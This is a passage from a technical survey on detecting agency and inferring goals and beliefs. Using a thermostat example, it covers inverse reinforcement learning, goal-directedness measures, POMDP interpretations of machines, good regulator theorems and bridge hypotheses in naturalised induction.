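The agent mixture uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with good behaviour and looks for the reward, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. To solve this problem, Ng and Russell (2000) begin *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by describing every reward for which the observed policy is optimal.

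Let the reward depend only on the state, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total discounted reward to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The derivation in Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$. In other words, the action that the policy takes must lead to states at least as good, on average, as any other action would. If the reward is zero everywhere, then $V^\pi$ is zero everywhere too, both sides are equal, and every policy passes. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* puts it, the zero reward is always a possible solution, though a silly one.

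If the reward depends only on whether the room is cold or warm, the thermostat's behaviour is optimal only when both states have the same reward. Since the thermostat turns the heater on in a cold room, a warm room must be worth at least as much as a cold one. Since it turns the heater off in a warm room, where a draught could then cool the room, a warm room can be worth no more than a cold one. The two must therefore have equal value, which happens only if they have equal rewards. The thermostat is thus optimal only for someone who doesn't care about the temperature. To infer a preference for warmth, the observer has to let the reward depend on fuel use as well, or allow that the thermostat may be bad at maximising its reward.

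Ng and Russell avoid the zero reward by looking for a reward under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Most later work instead assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. This lets an observer learn from imperfect behaviour if the mistakes are random, but people's mistakes often are not random.

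### Separating what someone wants from how they plan

Goals are much harder to infer from behaviour when the person may make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward and $p$ is a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skills and biases. The observer knows only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

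Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof pairs any reward $R$ with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy $\pi$. The result holds even if the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state. If the person were known to be optimal, watching them in enough different environments would narrow down the reward, but this may not help when the planner is unknown. A machine trying to serve the person's reward could then do very badly, because whatever policy it follows, its shortfall under some compatible reward is at least half as large as the worst possible.

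Theorems of this sort usually lose their force once one prefers simpler explanations. The surprising part of the paper is that simplicity doesn't settle the matter here. The thermostat has at least five decompositions:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follow the existing rule, whatever the reward | Always 0 |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the existing rule, otherwise 0 |
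| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the existing rule, otherwise 0 |
| Look one minute ahead and choose the best action | 1 for a warm room, minus 0.6 for using the heater |
| Look one minute ahead and choose the worst action | The negative of the reward above |

The first three pairs work for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Running a pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs consist of the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The last pair differs from the fourth only by two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to tell a person's reward from its exact opposite.

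This depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the true pair could be written as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can briefly express a few basic operations, such as negating a reward or picking the largest of several numbers. They also show that taking running time into account doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, at least if planners can read the code that computes a reward.

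Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in their argument. Their proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the pair people would call reasonable is far from the simplest, which they only conjecture. They argue that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that despite long effort nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

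These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may compute it from their real preferences and biases, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. The same kind of argument would also suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, since one could always put the whole of history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, though physicists don't usually worry about this.

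The reply works better against the first three pairs than against the last. A few extra bits of information would exclude those three by name, although near copies would take their place. The reversed pair remains a candidate even if the conjecture is false. Its description is at most longer than the original's by the few bits needed for the minus signs, and which of the two is shorter can depend on the language.

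Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People make these assumptions all the time when they judge one another, and they often agree. Orseau and colleagues' error rate is one such assumption. They let it go as high as 1, which allowed the thermostat's goal and its opposite to tie. Kenton and colleagues made a stronger assumption when they required agents to respond optimally to every change.

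Another possibility is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to beat her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his behaviour that he will win. The two goals are opposites here but lead to the same move. However, a program that estimates the odds from the cards differs from one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour. Reading the program shows which goal Alice has only if one can tell what its variables refer to.

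### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

A measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal can do without a full account of its planner. MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success that an agent could have, they take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. By the principle of *maximum entropy*, this adds no assumptions beyond the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

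$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, s]\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid a', s]\big)},$$

where $u$ is the utility and $\beta$ measures competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the agent chooses the best action more and more reliably. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy $\pi$ is the lead of the best of these predictions over a random guess:

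$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right].$$

With several decisions, one adds up the terms. For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

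Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, even if the constant is negative. A mouse that always avoids cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility that its decisions can't affect.

The thermostat's score depends on whether the utility counts fuel use. In the long run, the room is cold one time in three. Over a single minute that starts with those odds, the thermostat scores zero if the utility depends only on whether the room is warm at the end. It leaves the room warm two times in three, and so would a heater that switched on at random half the time. The random heater does worse when the room starts cold and better when it starts warm, and the two differences cancel. But the thermostat uses less fuel. If the utility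 is 1 for warmth minus 0.6 for using the heater, the thermostat's rule is the only optimal one, and it scores the maximum of 0.69.

When the observer doesn't know the utility, the score is the highest that any utility in a chosen class achieves. The class has to be restricted, because if it includes utilities over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility that rewards exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

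The score also can't distinguish a final goal from the means to it. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will score at least as highly for some utility about tomorrow as for any utility about next week. One advantage is that the observer needn't wait until next week for evidence. But Kenton and colleagues designed their terminal arrows to draw this distinction.

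MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. An agent that followed the best policy except for random moves 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the true reward, and one that moved at random half the time scored 0.20. They then made the task easier by adding goal squares. An optimal policy scored 37.8 with one goal square but only 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. When they used a neural network to search for the utility, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted it better. Such a search gives only a lower bound, and with one goal square the network's score of 34.3 was below the true reward's 37.8.

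In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such score measures an objective property. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse that searches and a mouse that wanders both score zero. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed then depends on how one models the situation. But if both moves have the same utility, the definition gives zero again, which seems right for a choice that makes no difference.

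Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. If the record contains only one kind of food, all three goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the cheese, each of which has to anticipate the other. Treating the second mouse's habits as part of the first mouse's environment is a problem because the score compares what the first mouse did with policies it didn't follow, and the second mouse might have responded to those differently. Methods from game theory can represent these responses, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

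Everitt and colleagues first test what a system can do, then measure how fully it uses those capabilities for a given task. This avoids mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of interest, but the experimenter has to choose the task.

### A record with its columns already labelled

All of these methods replace reward with a utility that helps to predict behaviour, which an observer can look for, but they leave observation and action as primitives. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a list of states and actions, and MacDermott and colleagues start from variables that someone has proposed as decisions. Their method also requires running other policies in the environment, which is impossible with a record of behaviour alone.

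The choice of inputs can reverse the conclusion. The same hour of the thermostat's record can be analysed with the room as the system, the heater as its input and the room's next state as its output. The room is always warm after "on" and warm half the time after "off". A device mixture with a separate error rate for each input fits this record well, but an agent with a single error rate does not. With one candidate goal for each possible rule, the probability that the room is an agent is about 0.0005.

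We can add a column for the draught, which we assume blows in half of the "on" minutes and half of the "off" minutes. The room's behaviour then becomes completely predictable, because it goes cold only when the heater is off and the draught blows. The device mixture has to learn four separate error rates, while the agent mixture still has only one. There are now 16 possible rules and 16 candidate goals, and the probability that the room is an agent rises to 0.99.

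## Reading beliefs and goals from internal states

A record of behaviour is consistent with many goals, but the systems that could have produced it may differ internally, like the two programs that could explain Alice's call at poker. Such a program has states and rules for moving between them, so reading beliefs from it requires a test for when a state counts as a belief. One proposal is that a state can count as a belief if the system's states change as the corresponding beliefs should.

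### States as beliefs

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposes a way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs. A *machine* has a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$ that gives the probability of moving from state $m$ to state $m'$ on input $i$. To interpret the machine, an observer adds a model of a hidden world and an *interpretation map*. The model, $\kappa(h', i \mid h)$, gives the probability that the world moves from hidden state $h$ to $h'$ and sends the machine input $i$. The interpretation map, $\psi$, assigns each internal state $m$ a belief, which consists of a probability $\psi(h \mid m)$ for each hidden state $h$.

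The interpretation is *consistent* if the following holds whenever the machine can move from $m$ to $m'$ on an input $i$ that the model allows:

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', i \mid h)\, \psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h,\,h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h)\, \psi(h \mid m)}.$$

The right side is the old belief updated by Bayes's rule, and the left side is the belief the observer has assigned to the state the machine reaches. Someone who knows the machine's transitions can check whether the two agree.

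For example, suppose a machine stores a single whole number $k$, adding 1 for each head it receives and subtracting 1 for each tail. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads 3/4 of the time or one that lands heads 1/4 of the time. State $k$ then represents odds of $3^k$ to 1 in favour of the first coin. Adding 1 triples these odds and subtracting 1 divides them by three, which are the correct updates for a head and a tail.

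A second machine stores the number of heads and the number of tails separately. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. But the difference between its two numbers behaves exactly like $k$, so the observer can also interpret it as choosing between the same two coins. Both interpretations are consistent, and the machine's dynamics give no reason to prefer either.

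The paper calls an input *subjectively impossible* if the model gives it a probability of zero. The equation does not restrict how the machine responds to such an input, so the machine may move to any state and the interpretation is still consistent.

### Adding actions and a goal

A machine that only updates beliefs is a reasoner but not an agent, because it has no actions or goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022) add both in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They use a *Moore machine*, a machine whose output $\omega(m)$ depends only on its internal state $m$. The observer's model becomes $\kappa(h', i \mid h, a)$, so the hidden world can respond to an action $a$, and the consistency equation uses the machine's own output as that action, $a = \omega(m)$.

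The observer also supplies a reward $r(h, a)$. Together with the model, this makes a POMDP, and every POMDP has a best action for each belief. Let $b$ be a belief, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $b_{a,i}$ the belief that Bayes's rule gives after action $a$ and input $i$. The best achievable total of discounted rewards satisfies

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_h b(h)\, r(h,a) + \gamma \sum_i P(i \mid b, a)\, V^*(b_{a,i}) \Big],$$

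and an optimal policy $\pi^*$ picks an action that achieves the maximum. The machine has a consistent interpretation as a solution to the POMDP if its beliefs update correctly and

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

for every internal state $m$. In words, the machine must always do what would be best if the belief assigned to its current state were its actual belief. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

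A program that solves a POMDP in the usual way, by keeping track of the belief $b$ and looking up the best action, clearly meets this definition because it is a Moore machine whose states are the beliefs themselves. Biehl and Virgo build an example from a solution Sondik published in 1978. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output changes when that number passes 0.1188. Their definition also covers machines whose states merely stand for beliefs, as $k$ does in the coin example.

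In Biehl and Virgo's approach, the reward is part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives it. This makes it easier to detect agents, because an observer doesn't have to find a reward signal in the machine. Dennett, and later Orseau and colleagues, asked whether assuming a goal makes behaviour easier to predict. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that the observer already knows the machine's dynamics, and ask whether beliefs and a goal are consistent with them. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they ignore how the machine came to exist.

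### The thermostat as an optimal agent

The strip and the heater form a Moore machine. Its internal state is the state of the strip, its input is the temperature of the room, and its output is "on" in the cold state and "off" in the warm state. The natural interpretation map sends the strip's cold state to certainty that the room is cold, and its warm state to certainty that the room is warm. The observer can use the table of how the room responds to the heater as the model.

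The interpretation is consistent in both of the strip's states. When the strip is in its cold state, the heater is on, so the model predicts a warm room. The input "warm" then moves the strip to its warm state, which stands for the correct new belief. The input "cold" is subjectively impossible here, so consistency doesn't constrain the strip's response to it. When the strip is in its warm state, the heater is off, and the model assigns equal probability to a warm room and a cold room. Either input reveals the room's temperature and moves the strip to the matching state.

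For the reward, let the machine earn 1 if the room is warm at the end of the minute, minus a heating cost $c$ if the heater was on. Write $V_c$ and $V_w$ for the total discounted reward that the thermostat expects when the room is cold and when it is warm. Following its own rule gives

$$V_c = 1 - c + \gamma V_w, \qquad V_w = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(V_c + V_w).$$

Let $D = V_w - V_c$ be the advantage of starting in a warm room. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $D = c - \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}D$, and therefore

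$$D = \frac{2c-1}{2+\gamma}.$$

The rule is optimal if the thermostat can't gain by departing from it for one minute, in either state:

- In a cold room, leaving the heater off earns nothing this minute and leaves the room cold, so it is worth $\gamma V_c$. Heating is better by $(1 - c) + \gamma D$.
- In a warm room, heating earns $1 - c$ and keeps the room warm, so it is worth $1 - c + \gamma V_w$. Leaving the heater off is better by $c - \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}D$, which is equal to $D$.

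If $c$ is between 1/2 and 1, then $D$ and $1 - c$ are both positive, so both differences are positive for any discount factor from 0 up to 1. The thermostat's rule is therefore the only optimal one. For example, with $c = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, following the rule from a cold room has a value of about 4.62, compared with 4 for heating all the time.

If heating costs less than 1/2, it is better to heat a warm room too. If it costs more than 1, a thermostat that maximizes only the present minute's reward should never heat, but one that also counts future rewards still should if the cost is below $2/(2-\gamma)$. If each minute's reward depended on the temperature before the heater had any effect, heating would raise the reward only a minute later, and with $c = 0.6$ the rule would be optimal only for discount factors of at least 0.46.

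### Other interpretations of the same strip

The calculation shows that the thermostat can be interpreted as an agent that wants warmth and dislikes fuel bills, but other interpretations are just as consistent.

| Interpretation | Belief when the strip is in its cold state | Effect of "on" in the model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | The room is cold | Warms the room | 1 for a warm room, minus 0.6 for "on" |
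| Indifferent heater | The room is cold | Warms the room | Always 0 |
| Cooler | The room is warm | Cools the room | 1 for a cold room, minus 0.6 for "on" |
| Indicator | The room is cold | None | 1 for "on" in a cold room or "off" in a warm one |

The indifferent heater has the zero reward. This reward makes every action optimal, so it fits the thermostat's behaviour as it would fit any other.

Exchanging "hot" and "cold" everywhere in the model gives the cooler. "On" now always makes the room cold. With the cooler off, a warm room stays warm and a cold one warms up half the time. A warm room produces the input that engineers call "cold". The calculation is otherwise the same, so the strip is now an optimal air conditioner.

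Under the definition, the cooler is only the heater with its hidden states renamed, because hidden states are just members of a set and nothing connects them to real rooms. So an observer can't tell from an interpretation whether the strip's states are about heat or cold, and has to look at what the strip is connected to.

The indicator is a different POMDP, not the same one with new names. In its model, a new coin toss sets the room's temperature every minute, and the output affects nothing, like a lamp that shows whether a room is cold. Biehl and Virgo note that a model may include such discrepancies, and that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the hidden world.

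A version of the indicator reward works for every deterministic Moore machine. The hidden world is a copy of the machine, with the same states and the same response to each input, and the inputs arrive at random. Each internal state of the machine is interpreted as certainty that the copy is in that state. These beliefs always update correctly because the machine and its copy change state together. The reward is 1 when the output is the one the machine produces in the copy's current state, and 0 otherwise. Since outputs don't affect the copy, the machine's own rule is the only optimal policy. Every deterministic Moore machine is therefore an agent relative to some POMDP whose reward is not zero everywhere.

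Biehl and Virgo suggest that an algorithm for discovering agents could search for a POMDP that a given machine solves. For deterministic machines, the search would always succeed. To be informative, the algorithm would need to prefer some POMDPs to others, which would again raise the difficulties of preferring simple explanations of behaviour.

### Consistent but wrong

The consistency equation doesn't include the machine's real surroundings. This is deliberate, since someone can reason correctly from false premises. In the literature on the free energy principle, by contrast, the model usually comes from the dynamics of the real environment and so can't differ from it.

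Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the thermostat by itself is not an agent, because its rule doesn't change in response. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, the rewiring doesn't affect whether the thermostat is an agent, because the strip and its outputs are the same as before. The thermostat is still an optimal agent relative to the original POMDP, but its model is now false. Once the room is cold it stays cold, yet every minute the model predicts with certainty that the room is about to become warm, so each new "cold" input is subjectively impossible. The thermostat never learns from this, because the model is a fixed part of the interpretation.

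The observer may choose any model, including one that the machine's surroundings constantly contradict. This freedom is useful for describing a mistaken agent as mistaken, which a definition based on success could not do. But it also makes it easier to count a machine as an agent.

### Exact updating and noise

The definition is too permissive for deterministic machines but very restrictive for noisy ones. Virgo and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for machines with finitely many states, consistency depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If every transition is possible on every input, the only consistent interpretations assign the same belief to every state. This is because Bayes's rule gives a single new belief for each input, and every state the machine could have moved to must stand for that belief.

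This rules out a slightly faulty thermostat. Suppose the strip ends up in the wrong state one minute in ten, or even one in a million, whatever the temperature. Every transition is then possible, so both states of the strip must stand for the same belief. But the two states produce different outputs, and a policy gives only one action for each belief. The faulty thermostat therefore cannot be interpreted as solving any POMDP, even one with a reward of zero.

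An observer can avoid this result by moving the machine's boundary. If the input is the reading that reaches the strip, with any error already in it, then the strip follows its input perfectly and all the earlier interpretations are available again. So whether a noisy thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the noise is inside or outside the machine, which the definition takes as given. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they exclude approximate inference, to keep the concepts simple, and that they start with a machine whose inputs and outputs someone has already identified.

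The room shows how much depends on the second assumption. It can be treated as a machine whose input is the heater's state and whose output is its own temperature. When the room is warm and the heater is off, the draught determines whether the room becomes cold or stays warm. If the model allows "off" at that point, both states of the room must stand for the same belief, and the definition fails as it did for the faulty strip. The only interpretations left are those in which a warm room is certain that the heater will come on, although the heater is in fact off in every warm minute.

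This suggests a simple test to tell the thermostat from the room: the model must allow every input that actually occurs. The strip passes this test and the room fails it. But if the observer counts the draught as another input to the room, the room becomes deterministic and passes too, because its hidden world can be a copy of the room itself. Adding a column for the draught had the same effect on the room under Orseau and colleagues' method.

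### Regulators and their models

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that a device can regulate a system well only if it is a model of that system. Their proof covered only regulators that are not needlessly complex, and researchers in artificial life have since built many robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version that covers every system able to keep something within bounds. It uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities, and a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently attribute one to it.

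The agent is a deterministic Moore machine with states $x$, and the environment is a deterministic machine with states $y$. The observer chooses a *good set* $G$ of the pairs $(x, y)$ that count as success. Success may depend on the environment's state, such as a room being between 19 and 25 degrees, or on the agent's, such as an animal's body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* $R$ that contains at least one pair, lies within $G$, and is never left once the two systems are in it.

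Given $R$ and $G$, the belief and the goal assigned to each state of the agent are

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}, \qquad \phi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in G\,\}.$$

An agent in state $x$ "believes" that the environment is in one of the states in $\psi(x)$, and it is satisfied if the environment is in one of the states in $\phi(x)$. After the agent acts and receives an input, its new belief set must contain every environment state that would follow from the action, starting from some state in the old set, and that matches the input. The new set may also contain other states, which represents forgetting.

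By the theorem, the agent is a good regulator, with these two sets, exactly when its beliefs update consistently, every belief lies within the corresponding goal, and at least one belief is not empty. The proof is short because each condition on beliefs restates a condition on $R$. In particular, the beliefs update consistently exactly when the two systems can't leave $R$. An earlier related result required the agent to observe its environment fully, but this theorem doesn't.

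Suppose the thermostat's task is never to let the room stay cold for two minutes in a row. We can make the environment deterministic by including a timetable of all future draughts in its state. The working thermostat succeeds under any timetable if, at the start, the room is warm or has only just turned cold and the strip's state matches the room's. The strip's warm state then stands for the belief that the room is warm, and its cold state for the belief that the room has just turned cold.

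However, a thermostat whose heater is stuck off also counts as a good regulator, because the definition requires only one suitable starting point. If the room starts warm and the timetable contains no draughts, the room never gets cold. The theorem assigns this broken thermostat the belief that the room is warm and that no draught will ever blow. Virgo and colleagues expect their results to extend easily to environments with several possible next states. A regulating set would then have to withstand every possible draught, so the broken thermostat would no longer qualify as a good regulator.

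Their extreme case is a doorstop. It has only one state, so the belief assigned to it never changes and amounts to "the door is in one of the positions in which I can hold it". They call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They account for robots that succeed without an apparent model by saying that the theorem gives these robots a model too, but one that may be as trivial as the doorstop's. They don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is, so the theorem can't yet distinguish models like the detective's from models like the doorstop's.

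The definition of regulation treats the agent and the environment almost identically. Virgo and colleagues say that calling one of them the regulator is a stance the observer takes. The observer must choose the boundary, the good set and the regulating set before the theorem can supply the beliefs.

### Systems that change their own rules

Two recent proposals look for a special kind of internal organisation instead of asking whether an observer could interpret a system as an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes by how they turn an input $I$ into a response $R$. Leaving out random noise, the classes are:

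| Class | Rule | Description |
|---|---|---|
| I | $R(t) = \alpha(t)\, I(t)$ | The system scales its input and keeps no memory of it |
| II | $R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)]$ | A fixed rule transforms the input and may use a memory of past inputs |
| III | $R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t]$, with $\mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$ | The system's own responses change the rule |

Under this proposal, only systems in Class III can be agents, though not all of them are. Simple reflexes belong to Class I. Class II may include some people with blindsight, who respond to things they are not aware of seeing and report no sense of having chosen the response.

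Kagan and colleagues tested their measurements on three simulated devices. The first, which they call a thermostatic switch, multiplies its input by one of two fixed numbers. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before. The third is a memristor that also adjusts the strength and offset of its input according to slow averages of its own activity. They fed in a regular wave and plotted output against input. The plot showed two straight lines for the switch, a repeating loop for the ordinary memristor, and a gradually drifting loop for the adaptive one. When they fed in a wave that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive memristor's sensitivity rose, while the ordinary one's settled to a constant.

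The measurements therefore distinguish three devices that the researchers had designed to differ in this way. They don't test whether agents need to be in Class III, since none of the devices is an agent by any independent standard. The switch is also a poor example of a thermostat, because a timer changes its setting regardless of the input. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers generally use both names for the same kind of controller.

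The boundary between Classes II and III is harder to defend. The ordinary memristor's response changes with its internal state, but Kagan and colleagues count its rule as fixed because its equations stay the same. The adaptive memristor's equations also stay the same, so if its adjustable strength and offset count as internal state, it is a Class II device with a longer memory. Someone has to decide which quantities belong to the state and which to the rule, just as someone had to draw the rule nodes for Kenton and colleagues' method.

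Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want a definition of agency strong enough for discussions of responsibility. They object that Moore machines describe agents and environments in the same way, and that attributing beliefs to a system from outside doesn't explain what starts an action. In their view, an agent must contain a higher level that influences the lower one.

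The difficulty is that higher-level quantities usually *supervene* on lower-level ones, meaning they can't change unless the lower-level ones do. For example, the temperature of a gas can't change unless the motion of its molecules changes. If the higher-level quantities $X$ are a function $b(x)$ of the lower-level quantities $x$, any law that mentions $X$ can be rewritten with $b(x)$ in its place, so $X$ adds nothing.

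Ohmura and colleagues therefore look for something at the higher level that can change by itself. Their example has two neural networks, $X^1$ and $X^2$, each of which is a function determined by its physical connections. The system has a target equation, such as $X^1X^2 = X^2X^1$, which says that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. The difference between the two sides is an error, and the lower level adjusts the connections to reduce it. A list of symbols $c$ specifies which equation is the target, and a separate law changes the list:

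$$c_{T+1},\, w_{T+1} = P(c_T,\, w_T).$$

Here $w$ stands for other quantities the law may use. Changing the list changes the error without directly altering the connections, which then adjust to the new target. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law $P$ with the "I" that starts an action, and they count a system that contains this law as an agent. The ordinary thermostat has no such law, because nothing in it changes what counts as an error.

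However, a heating controller might qualify if it has a timer and keeps a bedroom as warm as the hall by day and as warm as the kitchen by night. The temperatures supervene on the motion of the air, the heater reduces the difference between two of them, and the timer changes the target according to its own law. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish agents that only switch goals from those that generate goals or determine their own actions, but their equations don't seem to exclude the timer.

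The list of symbols must also be stored somewhere physical. If the lower level includes that storage, a single law describes the whole system, and $P$ is one part of it. The higher level is then independent because the lower-level description leaves the storage out. Ohmura and colleagues report no simulation or experiment, and they say it is unclear how to intervene on such symbols in a real brain.

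## Finding a program inside a world

An observer must find a machine before reading beliefs from its states. An agent that tries to learn physics has a similar problem with its own observations. Even if it had a complete theory of the world, giving the state of every particle at every moment, it couldn't check the theory against what it saw without a *bridge hypothesis*, which specifies which physical events are its observations. *Naturalised induction* is the wider problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.

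### Trading physics for a bridge

Bensinger's example is an agent that sees coloured tiles. Suppose it sees one a minute, each red, green or blue. On one account, the world contains tiles of three colours, and a fairly complicated rule determines which comes next. The bridge is short, because the agent sees the colour of the tile in front of it. On another account, the world contains only black and white tiles and follows a simpler rule. The bridge is longer, because it must specify that two black tiles look red, that a black tile followed by a white one looks green, and so on.

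If the two accounts predict the same colours, nothing the agent sees can favour either. A preference for simplicity may not help. If the first account needs 120 bits for the physics and 10 for the bridge, and the second needs 90 and 40, both total 130. In the extreme case, the physics is only a clock, and the bridge contains a program that works out the colour for each minute. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar freedom in splitting a policy into a planner and a reward, since either part could contain nearly all of the policy's complexity.

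An agent that only has to predict colours can ignore the difference. But if its goal is to have as many black tiles as possible, it needs to know whether black tiles exist.

### What a bridge costs

For a robot, the bridge has to pick out one camera in the universe and specify how the physical fields inside it become pixel values. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* in 2021, think this probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. AIXI's programs have to output observations, so any program that contains the laws of physics must also contain a bridge, and a theory that physicists consider simple is therefore not simple for AIXI.

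One defence of AIXI is that an ideal predictor loses only a fixed amount of accuracy by having to learn the bridge. If the bridge takes a thousand bits to describe, the predictor loses about a thousand bits' worth of accuracy in total compared with one that knew the bridge from the start. Kosoy and Appel reply that the loss can be far larger for practical learners. If an agent gets a reward only by guessing a password, each extra digit adds about three bits to the description of the game but multiplies the expected number of guesses by ten.

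A bridge also gives some absurd hypotheses short descriptions. Kosoy described one such hypothesis in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of Filan's podcast. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that physics works as usual until all its pixels are black, when a constant of nature changes. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of an observation, so this hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, and AIXI would take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it, because a law of nature that depended on one camera would have to describe that camera in terms of particles.

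Kosoy and Appel add that an agent like AIXI can't ask where it came from, so it can't favour a theory for explaining its existence, as people favour the theory of evolution for explaining theirs.

### One Turing machine inside another

To make the search for an agent precise, we can describe both the agent and the world as Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Let $A$ be the agent's machine and $M$ the world's. Whether the world contains the agent then depends on how the states of $A$ relate to the states of $M$.

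A very simple agent copies the bit in one cell to the cell on its right, returns to the first cell and halts.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | right | carry 0 |
| start | 1 | 1 | right | carry 1 |
| carry 0 | either | 0 | left | halt |
| carry 1 | either | 1 | left | halt |

A *simulation embedding* is a relation $R$ that pairs states of $A$ with states of $M$. The starting state of $A$ must have a partner, and $M$ must be able to match every step of $A$. If $\alpha$ stands for what a machine reads, what it writes and how it moves, the second condition is

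$$(p,q) \in R \ \text{ and } \ p \xrightarrow{\alpha} p' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \xrightarrow{\alpha} q' \ \text{ for some } q' \text{ with } (p',q') \in R.$$

$M$ can do anything before and after it runs the agent, so the world may run the agent once or many times, and an anvil may destroy it between runs. But once a run starts, $M$ goes through all the agent's steps without a break. Nothing else in the world can change while the agent is deciding, so an anvil can't destroy it partway through a run.

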